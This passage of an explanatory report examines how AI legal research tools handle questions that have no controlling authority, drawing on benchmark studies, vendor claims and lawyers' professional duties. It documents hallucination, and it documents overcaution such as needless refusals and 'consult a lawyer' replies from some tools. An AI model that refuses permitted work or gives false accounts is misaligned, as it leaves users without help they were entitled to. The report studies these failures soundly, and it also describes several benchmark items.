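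They also trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Training can also use pairs of replies, as in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the retrieved passage says the court "may" do so. The preferred reply is "No" and explains that the passage does not say the court must. The rejected reply says that the context is insufficient. When the researchers remove the relevant passages, abstaining becomes the preferred reply.

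This teaches a model not to refuse when it has useful text. But the passage doesn't fully support the "No" in the preferred reply, because another rule could require the judge to excuse the juror. "This passage permits it but does not require it" would be safer.

### Agreement and stated confidence

A tool can also detect guesses by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how many answers agree. If agreement is low, the tool abstains. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for the same birthday were a clear sign that its answers were guesses.

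Joren and colleagues used a more elaborate version for open models. They sampled 20 answers to each question, then asked the model five times whether its answer was correct, and turned the replies into a probability. Because so many queries to commercial models would be expensive, they asked those models once for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

Agreement between samples is weak evidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the search keeps retrieving the same overruled case, 20 samples may well repeat the same outdated rule. Agreement that no authority exists is equally weak evidence when every sample relies on the same failed search. Asking the model to state a probability takes less compute than drawing many samples, but the probability is only useful if answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

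### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set the threshold from the tool's record on questions with known answers, so they do not need the confidence scores to be accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work on conformal abstention as one approach to reducing hallucinations.

The developer starts with *n* calibration questions, runs the tool on all of them, and records each answer's confidence score and whether it was right. For any threshold τ, let W(τ) be the number of these questions on which the tool would answer and be wrong. A higher threshold means fewer answers, so W(τ) can only fall or stay the same as τ rises. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which

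(W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable rate of wrong answers. With 999 questions and α = 5%, the tool may get at most 49 wrong. On average, the chance that it answers the next question wrongly is then no more than 5%, even if its confidence scores are poor. Poor scores only make it refuse more often.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the calibration questions. This assumption often fails in law. A Supreme Court decision can make last year's correct answers wrong, and users may ask about immigration when the tool was calibrated on contract questions.

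Even when the assumption holds, the 5% limit applies only to the average error rate, so errors could be rare in contract law and common in immigration law. The rate is also a share of all questions asked, including those the tool refuses. If the tool answers one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

A developer could limit false reports of absence in the same way, by defining W(τ) to count those instead. The calibration set would be difficult to build, because lawyers would have to establish for each question whether controlling authority exists. If they overlooked a case, the guarantee would rest on a wrong label.

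### A legal test with the right holding removed

Demir tested several of these methods on legal authority using CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. When a court cites a case, it often summarizes that case's holding in parentheses. Each CaseHOLD question leaves out this summary, and the task is to pick it from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

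Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, chosen at random, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so "none" became the right answer. In one of these questions, the court had cited *In re Bernal* while refusing to introduce a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. All six ordinary language models in the study picked the same wrong holding for that question. The models came from five companies, so even agreement between separately developed models can be misleading.

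The study also included four "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives results for seven of the ten models. The last column is calculated from Demir's error rates.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when a holding was right | "None" answers that were correct |
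|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 55% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 74% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% | 76% |

Jev was the least likely to pick a wrong holding, but its "none" answers were the least reliable, since the right holding was on the list in almost half of those cases. When pplx-decider answered "none", it was nearly always right, but it failed to give that answer on more than half of the questions where it was correct. Accuracy on the original test did not predict these differences. Gemini and pplx-decider tied at about 88%, yet pplx-decider was much more likely to pick a holding when none was right.

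A user can change how probable "none" must be before a decision model abstains. Without adjustment, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions that had no correct holding. Lowering the threshold until its needless abstentions rose to 4.2%, the same rate as Gemini's, increased this to 57.7%. Gemini recognised 62.2%, but cost about 55 times as much.

A language model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer should be accepted. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was right, and its average stated confidence in those wrong picks was 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but Demir notes that finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers.

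Combining two models helped more. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In these, a person had to look at a question even though the right holding was on the list.

By these figures, the combination is better than Gemini alone if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and most lawyers would surely put the ratio higher. At a ratio of ten, close to the λ = 9 used above, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

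Demir reports that combining the two models barely changed the share of correct results. But when a question has no right holding, the scoring counts the result as correct if the models disagree and a person has to review it. The tool has then avoided a wrong citation, but it has not reported an absence, because the lawyer cannot tell from the disagreement whether the right holding is missing.

Another experiment suggests that training can teach models to abstain. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, some with the right holding removed. Before training, the model answered "none" to most questions, including 58.1% of those with a right holding. After training, it answered "none" to only 7.2% of those with a right holding, and it picked a holding in 38.1% of the cases where none was right, close to Gemini's rate. This supports the view that guessing depends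 partly on what training rewards, although Demir ran the training only once.

The test is in some ways easier than legal research, because the model chooses from a fixed list and does not have to search. "None" means only that the right holding is not among the five, as when a tool rejects every passage it retrieved. A court may still have decided the question. Demir also notes that authority can be missing for other reasons, such as the case being overruled or coming from the wrong jurisdiction.

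The language models were mostly small, inexpensive ones run at their lowest reasoning setting, so the leading models might do better. The models may also have memorised the opinions, which are public. Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the citation. But replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so they did not rely much on recognising the case.

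### What general fact questions can tell us about law

For the leading models, the broadest recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and law is one of its six subject areas. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

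wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. This is narrower than hallucination as defined elsewhere in this report, because it ignores whether a cited source supports the answer. It is also easy to misread. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other five has a rate of 100%, while one that gets ten right and nine wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%.

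The rate varies widely between models. Around the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55% at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The rate can also change quickly between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

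When mistakes have serious consequences, a less knowledgeable model can be the better choice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, answering 68% of questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54 against 46. The net score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the scoring rule above with λ = 1. If so, Fable was wrong on about 22% of questions, and Carbon was right on about 58.6% and wrong on 4.6%.

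With λ = 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130, far worse than refusing every question. Fable would outscore Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had included a heavy penalty.

A law firm should be careful about applying these results to a legal tool. The questions in AA-Omniscience all have answers, so the test rewards a model for declining when it lacks the answer, but never for recognising that no answer exists. A model that declines every hard question could do well on it and still be unable to tell a lawyer that a point is unsettled. The test also measures a model's recall, while a legal tool gives the model retrieved passages. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no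 passages and on fewer than one in five when given them.

Still, a model's tendency to guess may partly carry over to legal tasks. In Demir's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding much less often than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and Google's larger models also have much lower hallucination rates than OpenAI's on AA-Omniscience. But this compares only two companies, and the two tests used different models. A firm could get better evidence by taking questions its lawyers have already researched, removing the controlling decision from the search results, and seeing whether the tool still gives an answer.

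## Wording the report, and the lawyer's duties when there is no authority

When a tool reports that it found no authority, the lawyer still has to decide whether to search again, argue from other courts' decisions, or advise the client to settle. Reports of the same search can lead to different choices, depending on what they include.

### A weak report and a strong one

Return to Raleigh before the Fourth Circuit has ruled, when the Sixth Circuit accepts text messages as written notice under the Shift Notice Act and the Ninth Circuit does not. A weak report might read:

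> There is no authority on whether text messages satisfy the Shift Notice Act. This area of law is evolving, and you should consult a qualified attorney.

The first sentence is false, because the Act itself is authority and two courts of appeals have interpreted it. The second is useless to someone who is already a qualified attorney. A strong report could read:

> As of December 1, 2026, this search found no decision that controls in the federal district court in Raleigh on whether a text message is "written notice" under the Shift Notice Act. The Act does not define "written notice". The Sixth Circuit has held that a text message qualifies, and the Ninth Circuit has held that it does not. The citator shows no negative treatment of either decision, but neither binds a court in North Carolina. The search covered the federal decisions in this database, including the 150 that cite the Act,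 and used text searches for "text message", "SMS" and "electronic notice". It did not check regulations under the Act, decisions available only in court files, decisions added after December 1, or Fourth Circuit rulings on the word "written" in other statutes.

The first sentence restates the question, so a lawyer whose client actually left a voicemail will notice the mistake. It also gives a date, because a Fourth Circuit ruling on December 2 would change the answer. The second paragraph is the most useful for drafting a brief, because it identifies the nearest authorities and explains that they do not control because they come from other circuits. For another question, the nearest decision might come from the right court but leave the point open, a situation that Taranukhin and Shwartz label "no address". The last paragraph shows the lawyer where to look next.

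Judges also report finding no authority. In 2022, Mark Stanford, a resident of a Mississippi nursing home, was burned in a fire-related accident. His brother had signed an agreement to send disputes to arbitration, and the Fifth Circuit had to decide whether that signature counted when Stanford had an adult son who ranked higher on the state's list of relatives who may make health decisions. Southwick (2025), in *Stanford v. Brandon Nursing*, wrote for the court that the statute was silent on "this precise point" and that "we have discovered no Mississippi caselaw" on it. The judges had also checked the official comments to the model law that Mississippi had copied, and found nothing instructive. Southwick identified the question, the state and the sources, and claimed only that the judges had found no decision.

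Taranukhin and Shwartz propose attaching a "warrant card" to each legal answer. Its minimum fields include the jurisdiction and date, the claims made, the sources offered for each claim, the binding force of those sources, and the harm that an unsupported claim could cause. A lawyer could see the full card, while a member of the public would get a plain-language version. The card suits positive answers, which a reader can check by opening the source, better than reports of absence. The main evidence for an absence is the search itself, and the card's minimum fields do not include the searches the tool ran.

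Sometimes the tool should ask a question before it reports anything. In one example, a tenant asks how many days there are to file a claim over broken heating. The recommended answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease and the date of notice, offers general steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. Reporting "no deadline found" would be dangerous because the tenant might conclude that no deadline exists.

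### What vendors' documentation describes

Vendors publish little about what their products display when a search finds nothing. On an undated product page, *Online legal research*, Thomson Reuters describes AI Jurisdictional Surveys, a Westlaw feature that compares the law of several states. The company says that if no precedent exists, the user will "receive a clear indication instead of a blank response". The page does not give the wording of that indication or explain how the software distinguishes a precedent that does not exist from one it failed to find.

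The word "precedent" is also misleading here, because it usually means a court decision. *Skill: AI jurisdictional surveys*, Thomson Reuters' instructions for the same feature in CoCounsel, advises users to ask questions that statutes and regulations can answer, so an empty entry for a state would be weak evidence about its case law.

Thomson Reuters' help page *Use Deep Research* says that Deep Research, Westlaw's agent, will provide arguments on both sides of an issue. The page also warns that the tool can be inaccurate and that lawyers should never rely on it for a brief or client advice without further research. It does not describe what the tool displays when it finds nothing.

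Other vendor instructions show how a question's wording can cause a false report of absence. According to Thomson Reuters' guide to CoCounsel's research skills, including a party's name can bring in irrelevant results and push out relevant ones. Thomson Reuters also directs users to other tools for finding a case by its citation, so someone who asks the research skill whether *Varghese* exists would be using it for a job the vendor assigns to those tools.

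LexisNexis' assistant, Protégé, also runs inside legal software from another company, Luminance. According to a notice on Luminance's help site, unlinked citations "indicate sources that could not be independently verified". This at least separates verified citations from unverified ones, but a missing link is easy to overlook.

A librarian's test, described in UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), gives a better idea of what users see. The librarian asked Protégé and Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys for a 50-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for severe distress caused by outrageous conduct. For most states, Protégé returned "no statutes or regulations identified". That is accurate about statutes and regulations, but judges created this claim and most of the law on it is in their decisions. The librarian had asked for a summary of "the law", so a reader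 new to the subject could conclude that most states do not recognise the claim.

For California, Westlaw's tool returned a note that the state's statutes do not directly define the claim, followed by a list of provisions that might be relevant. This is more useful than Protégé's response, which was again that it had identified no statutes or regulations. But Westlaw's tool had no entry for Mississippi, while Protégé did. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of a clear indication instead of a blank, although the product page may describe a different version.

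The librarian also ran Westlaw's older survey tool, which does not use generative AI. It relies on index tags that group different terms for the same idea, and it returned results for all 50 states. UNC Law Library cautions that more results are not necessarily more relevant, but the comparison suggests that some of the empty entries resulted from the choice of search terms.

### How readers respond to expressed uncertainty

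The best evidence on how people react to such wording comes from outside law. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers varied whether the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."), or not at all.

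When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. They still accepted some wrong answers, but fewer. The general wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. A legal tool might therefore do better to say "this search found no controlling decision" than "the law is unclear". However, the experiment tested doubts attached to an answer, and a report of absence gives the lawyer no answer to agree with.

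Vendors may worry that admitting gaps will reduce users' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to factual statements about subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures. This modestly supports specific wording such as "the 150 decisions that cite the Act" over "results may be incomplete".

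Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people rely heavily on a language model's answers whether or not the answers express certainty. A plain "no authority exists" may therefore be as persuasive as an emphatic one.

### Too many warnings and too few

The warning on the Deep Research help page applies to every answer, so it cannot help a lawyer decide which answers need the most checking. In the earlier example, 60 of the 760 empty results miss an existing authority. If every result carries the same warning, a lawyer has to recheck about 13 to find one missed authority.

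Now suppose the tool can identify 200 riskier results, and these contain 45 of the 60 authorities. The lawyer would recheck between four and five results for each authority found. But the other 560 results, which would no longer carry a warning, still contain 15 authorities. Finding one of those would take about 37 checks, or more than 12 hours at 20 minutes each. That would be excessive for a minor procedural point but may be reasonable when the client faces deportation.

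The comparison also depends on whether lawyers act on the warnings. If they act on every selective warning, they find 45 authorities with 200 checks. To find as many under the blanket warning, they would have to act on three quarters of the warnings, which means 570 checks. People who see the same sentence under every answer seem unlikely to do that. These figures are invented, and no vendor has published real ones. But selective warnings have the advantage whenever the tool is reasonably good at spotting its riskier results.

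In a high-risk matter, Taranukhin and Shwartz would give a tool no credit for how it handled the request if it presented an unsupported deadline as settled law. They would give it limited credit if it refused to answer at all, for example by saying only "consult a lawyer", when a narrower answer was available.

### What a lawyer may argue

A lawyer can argue a point without a controlling decision. In Raleigh, the worker's lawyer could cite the Ninth Circuit as persuasive authority, or draw an analogy to cases on whether an email satisfies other laws that require something in writing. The lawyers in *Stanford* argued mainly from the statute. The nursing home pointed to two other provisions and argued that a relative's rank matters only when relatives disagree. At oral argument, it acknowledged that the statute did not expressly state this.

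Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits such arguments in federal trial courts. As quoted in *Chapter §20.07 Rule 11 Sanctions*, it requires every legal contention to rest on current law or on a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing it or making new law. The lawyer certifies this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule therefore permits an argument that no court has accepted, but only after reasonable research.

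The absence of authority can protect a lawyer. In *Dorsey v. Dakota Rail, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota considered whether a law firm had acted improperly by opposing a motion to disqualify it from a bankruptcy case. There were relevant statutes but no controlling case law, and the court found that the firm's position "was not outside the bounds of proper advocacy". A lawyer who relied on a false report of absence would not have this protection, because the controlling case would exist.

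Lawyers do not have to label an argument as a request for new law, but the committee that revised Rule 11 in 1993 advised courts to be more tolerant of arguments labeled this way. The strong report above would make the labeling easy, because the lawyer could write that the Fourth Circuit has not decided the question and ask the judge to follow the Ninth.

### Asking a state's highest court

When the unsettled question concerns state law, a federal court may be able to ask the state's highest court for the answer. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have adopted a version of this procedure, called certification. It would not help in Raleigh, because the Shift Notice Act is a federal statute. A lawyer can request certification, but the decision "rests in the sound discretion of the federal court", as the Supreme Court held in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (quoted in *Certification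 Comes of Age*).

The judges in *Stanford* chose to certify the question to the Mississippi Supreme Court. Mississippi's rule allows this only if the question could decide all or part of the case and the state supreme court's decisions contain "no clear controlling precedents". The Fifth Circuit also weighs how close the question is, whether enough state law exists to answer it, respect for the state's courts, and practical problems such as delay. With no case law and no helpful comments, Southwick thought that predicting the state court's answer would be "a leap into the dark", a phrase from an earlier decision.

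Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, arguing that federal courts certify too often and should usually decide such questions themselves. He called the Fifth Circuit's test "theoretically bankrupt" and said the procedure's efficiency was overstated. His concern about efficiency has some merit, because the parties had spent years in court without a final answer on whether a judge or an arbitrator would hear the claim. But a federal court's guess would not bind Mississippi's courts, which could later reject it.

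A court may certify a question even when some precedent exists. 600 Camp's *When to Certify* (2026) describes *Cuevas Machine v. Calgon Carbon*, in which the Fifth Circuit certified a question about construction liens. Most of the limited case law dated from before the legislature overhauled the statute in 2014. A tool that returned those older cases without the date of the amendment would have made the question look more settled than it was.

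The rules also differ on which courts may certify questions. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rule 58.1. Certification*, only federal appellate courts may do so, not trial judges. The rule requires that there be "no controlling Supreme Court precedent", meaning precedent from the Texas Supreme Court. A report of absence prepared for a certification request should therefore specify the level of court, because the request needs to show that there is no Texas Supreme Court decision, but not that there is no Texas decision at all.

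### Disclosing adverse authority

Lawyers must sometimes cite a decision that hurts their client. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into binding rules. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* (2019) explains that under Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer must not knowingly fail to disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse to the client, if the other side has not disclosed it. The lawyer may still argue that the decision is wrong or does not apply.

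The text of the rule would not require the employer's lawyer in Raleigh to cite the Ninth Circuit's decision before the Fourth Circuit rules. A 1949 ABA ethics opinion used a broader test, which was whether the court "should clearly consider" the overlooked decision. The District of Columbia's version of the rule is narrower, since the comment published by the D.C. Bar limits the duty to adverse authority that is "dispositive of a question at issue".

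The word "knowingly" seems to exclude a lawyer who carelessly fails to find the case. Susan Saab Fortney, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, supports that limit but notes that it is difficult to prove what a lawyer knew. Proof is easier in some published cases because the lawyer had worked on the case that went uncited. In *State v. Tyler*, an Alaska case from 2001, a defence attorney failed to cite a leading decision in which the same attorney had represented a party.

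### How a false report can lead to a breach

Suppose the Fourth Circuit has now ruled that text messages are not written notice, but a tool's report to the employer's lawyer lists the question as still open in Raleigh. The lawyer repeats this in a brief and cites the Sixth Circuit. The worker's lawyer misses the ruling too.

The employer's lawyer has probably not breached Rule 3.3(a)(2) yet, because the lawyer does not know about the decision. But by relying on one poor search, the lawyer may already have fallen short of the duties of competence and diligence in Model Rules 1.1 and 1.3, and of the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires. The worker's lawyer may also have fallen short of the duties of competence and diligence by missing a decision that would probably have won the point.

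A week later, the employer's lawyer reads about the Fourth Circuit's ruling in a newsletter. If the case is still pending, Rule 3.3(a)(2) now requires the lawyer to disclose the ruling. Rule 3.3(a)(1) separately requires the lawyer to correct a false statement of material law made earlier to the court, so the lawyer must also correct the sentence that described the question as open. Staying silent would breach the duty of candour, even though the original mistake was honest.

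The lawyer's position is worse if the tool found the decision but misdescribed its force, as Lexis+ AI did when it listed *Lapham* among "some courts". A lawyer who opened the case and saw which court issued it would have trouble denying knowledge of it. A detailed search log could create the same difficulty by showing that the decision was on the lawyer's screen.

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that applies the Model Rules to generative AI. The committee advises lawyers to understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use, and to check the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Before filing, lawyers should correct errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority. A citation checker run on the draft would not catch such an omission.

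The committee allows less checking when a lawyer has already tested a tool. In its example, a lawyer who has compared a program's contract summaries with a smaller set of the documents and found them accurate may not need to read the whole collection by hand. A firm could test reports of absence in a similar way, using questions its lawyers have already researched. But good results on well-known federal statutes would be a poor reason to trust the tool on a county court's local rules. A lawyer about to tell a judge that no controlling authority exists should still run a second search of a different kind.

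## Tests of commercial legal research tools

Several independent studies have tested the tools that lawyers buy. Most of their questions have an answer in the law, so the studies show more about whether a tool finds authority than about whether it detects that none exists. The main exceptions are 22 questions put to products from 2024 and several hundred in a 2026 survey of state statutes.

### The Stanford study of 2024 products

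Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to search. They registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones a tool got wrong. Testing ended that May, so the results describe products that are more than two years old.

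Eighty questions covered general research, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision, and 22 contained a false premise. One of three graders scored each answer by hand. A fourth grader, who had seen only the written instructions, scored 48 of the answers and reached the same overall result for 85% of them.

The study counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid support. It counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant reply, or gave a correct answer without citations. The figures in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

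| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, but Practical Law's rate was that low because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4.

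Graders counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, including one that did not matter to the question. This put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. But length explains only part of the difference. If Lexis+ AI had kept its own error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, well below Westlaw's 44%.

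The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, but only 20% of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal cases, using a source about moral turpitude, which is unrelated. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in a case about the online game *Second Life* had recognised players' intellectual property, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the company being sued.

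Either kind of error can produce a false report of absence. For example, one Westlaw answer stated that *Reid v. Fargo*, a 1916 Supreme Court decision, did not mention an earlier case called *The Hesper*, even though the Court had expressly relied on that case.

### The 22 false-premise questions

For ten of these questions, the researchers reversed a real holding and asked for a case supporting the reversed version. One asked for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can be awarded attorney's fees. Another ten asked for cases with preposterous holdings, such as one about the theft of sunlight, and two concerned the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

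| Tool | Reversed holding (10) | Preposterous holding (10) | Fictional judge (2) | All accurate answers (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other category. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the study, calls this result optimistic. Agreement with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any commercial tool's hallucinations. At least in this study, the tools did not often invent support for a user's mistaken claim.

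The result depends heavily on a scoring rule that applied only to these questions. For them, the grading instructions count "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. For the other 180 questions, reporting that the sources contain nothing relevant counts as a refusal, and therefore as incomplete.

That rule makes some sense because the other questions have answers. But a tool that replied "I cannot find any information" to everything would get full marks on the 22 false-premise questions and never hallucinate on the other 180, even though each of those 180 replies could mislead a lawyer. The study has no separate category for false reports of absence. It counts one as a hallucination when the tool makes a false claim about the law, as Lexis+ AI did about *Lapham*, and as incomplete when the tool reports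 only that it found nothing relevant.

Westlaw's tool gave incomplete answers to 18 of the 20 questions that asked who wrote a named decision or when the court decided it. This information was available, since legal databases routinely record both facts. The published counts combine refusals with correct answers that lacked citations, so they don't show how many of the 18 were reports of absence.

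The rule also affects Ask Practical Law AI's score of one out of 22. Magesh and colleagues report that it refused to answer the vast majority of the false-premise questions. If the tool had added to those refusals that it found no relevant sources, the graders would have marked them correct, and the score could have risen to as much as 21 without any improvement in the search. The statement would have been true but nearly useless, because the tool searched practice guides instead of court decisions.

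For the ten reversed holdings, the scoring gives the same credit to answers that differ greatly in value. The researchers call citing the contrary decision the "gold-standard" response, but they also accept a report that no case exists or that the tool found none. A lawyer who asks for the Colorado case and is told that the tool found none may conclude that the question is open, when a Colorado court has ruled the other way. Lexis+ AI gave the gold-standard response to a question about whether negligent government action can violate the right to due process. Its answer stated that only intentional action can, and cited cases for both points.

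Unlike the legal tools, GPT-4 was told to cite case law and given the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary." The researchers did this to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but the instruction not to hedge probably also made GPT-4 less likely to express uncertainty. Its 43% hallucination rate may therefore be higher than it would be under a neutral prompt, and the commercial tools' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

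More surprisingly, GPT-4 did best on the false-premise questions, despite this instruction and without a search. One possible reason is that a search nearly always returns some text, which Joren and colleagues found can make a model less likely to abstain. But a difference of four questions out of 22 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 could also reject half of the questions on general knowledge alone, because they were absurd.

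None of the 22 questions is both plausible and undecided, as the question in Raleigh was before any court had ruled on it. Even the circuit-split questions ask for the rule in a circuit that has already chosen a side. The study therefore can't show whether the tools recognise an unsettled question.

### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for primary-law research, "which is not its intended use". Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) printed the objection and Stanford's reply that the company had denied multiple requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted a Thomson Reuters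 executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that the claim was about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested.

Both objections were fair. After Thomson Reuters granted access, the researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool and attributed the claim to the right product in the published article. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

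Thomson Reuters then announced that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, which Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared with Stanford's figure of 42%. In its reply, Thomson Reuters says that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggests that the study found more errors partly because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

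The study's counts allow a rough check of this explanation. Excluding the false-premise and factual questions, which are the least like ordinary research, leaves 150 questions. Westlaw's tool answered 67 of them (45%) accurately. Twenty of the 150 were about well-established rules, such as the four factors for deciding whether a use of copyrighted work is fair. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of these 20 and Lexis+ AI on none. Unusual questions therefore can't explain most of the gap. Strict grading may explain more of it, but Thomson Reuters' reply neither defines an accurate answer nor includes the questions.

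Magesh and colleagues respond that they aimed to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, using the kinds of question for which lawyers most need research. They did not try to estimate how often the tools fail in daily use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and lawyers' questions depend partly on what the vendors have told them the tools can do.

Writing for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a single error rate treats minor and serious errors alike. In Dahn's view, a wrong footnote in a correct answer does little harm because lawyers notice it when they read the source. Customers had by then submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the Westlaw tool, so even at 90% accuracy about 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate. Dahn accepted that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell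 to 1%.

That defence works better for wrong citations than for reports of absence. A lawyer can open a cited case and find that it doesn't support the answer. If the tool reports that no case exists, the lawyer may have nothing to open and has to repeat the search. Dahn does recommend further research, but repeating the whole search means the tool has saved little time.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but gave no figure. It also said that a version released in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues agree that their results do not cover that version. LexisNexis also used the study as advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, because Lexis+ AI had been accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

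The same page repeats the company's narrow guarantee that its linked citations are "hallucination-free". The researchers point out that a tool could meet this guarantee by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. The guarantee also does not cover an answer that reports an absence of authority and cites nothing.

### The Vals study of 2025

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published *VLAIR*, which compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and human lawyers. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and the products answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

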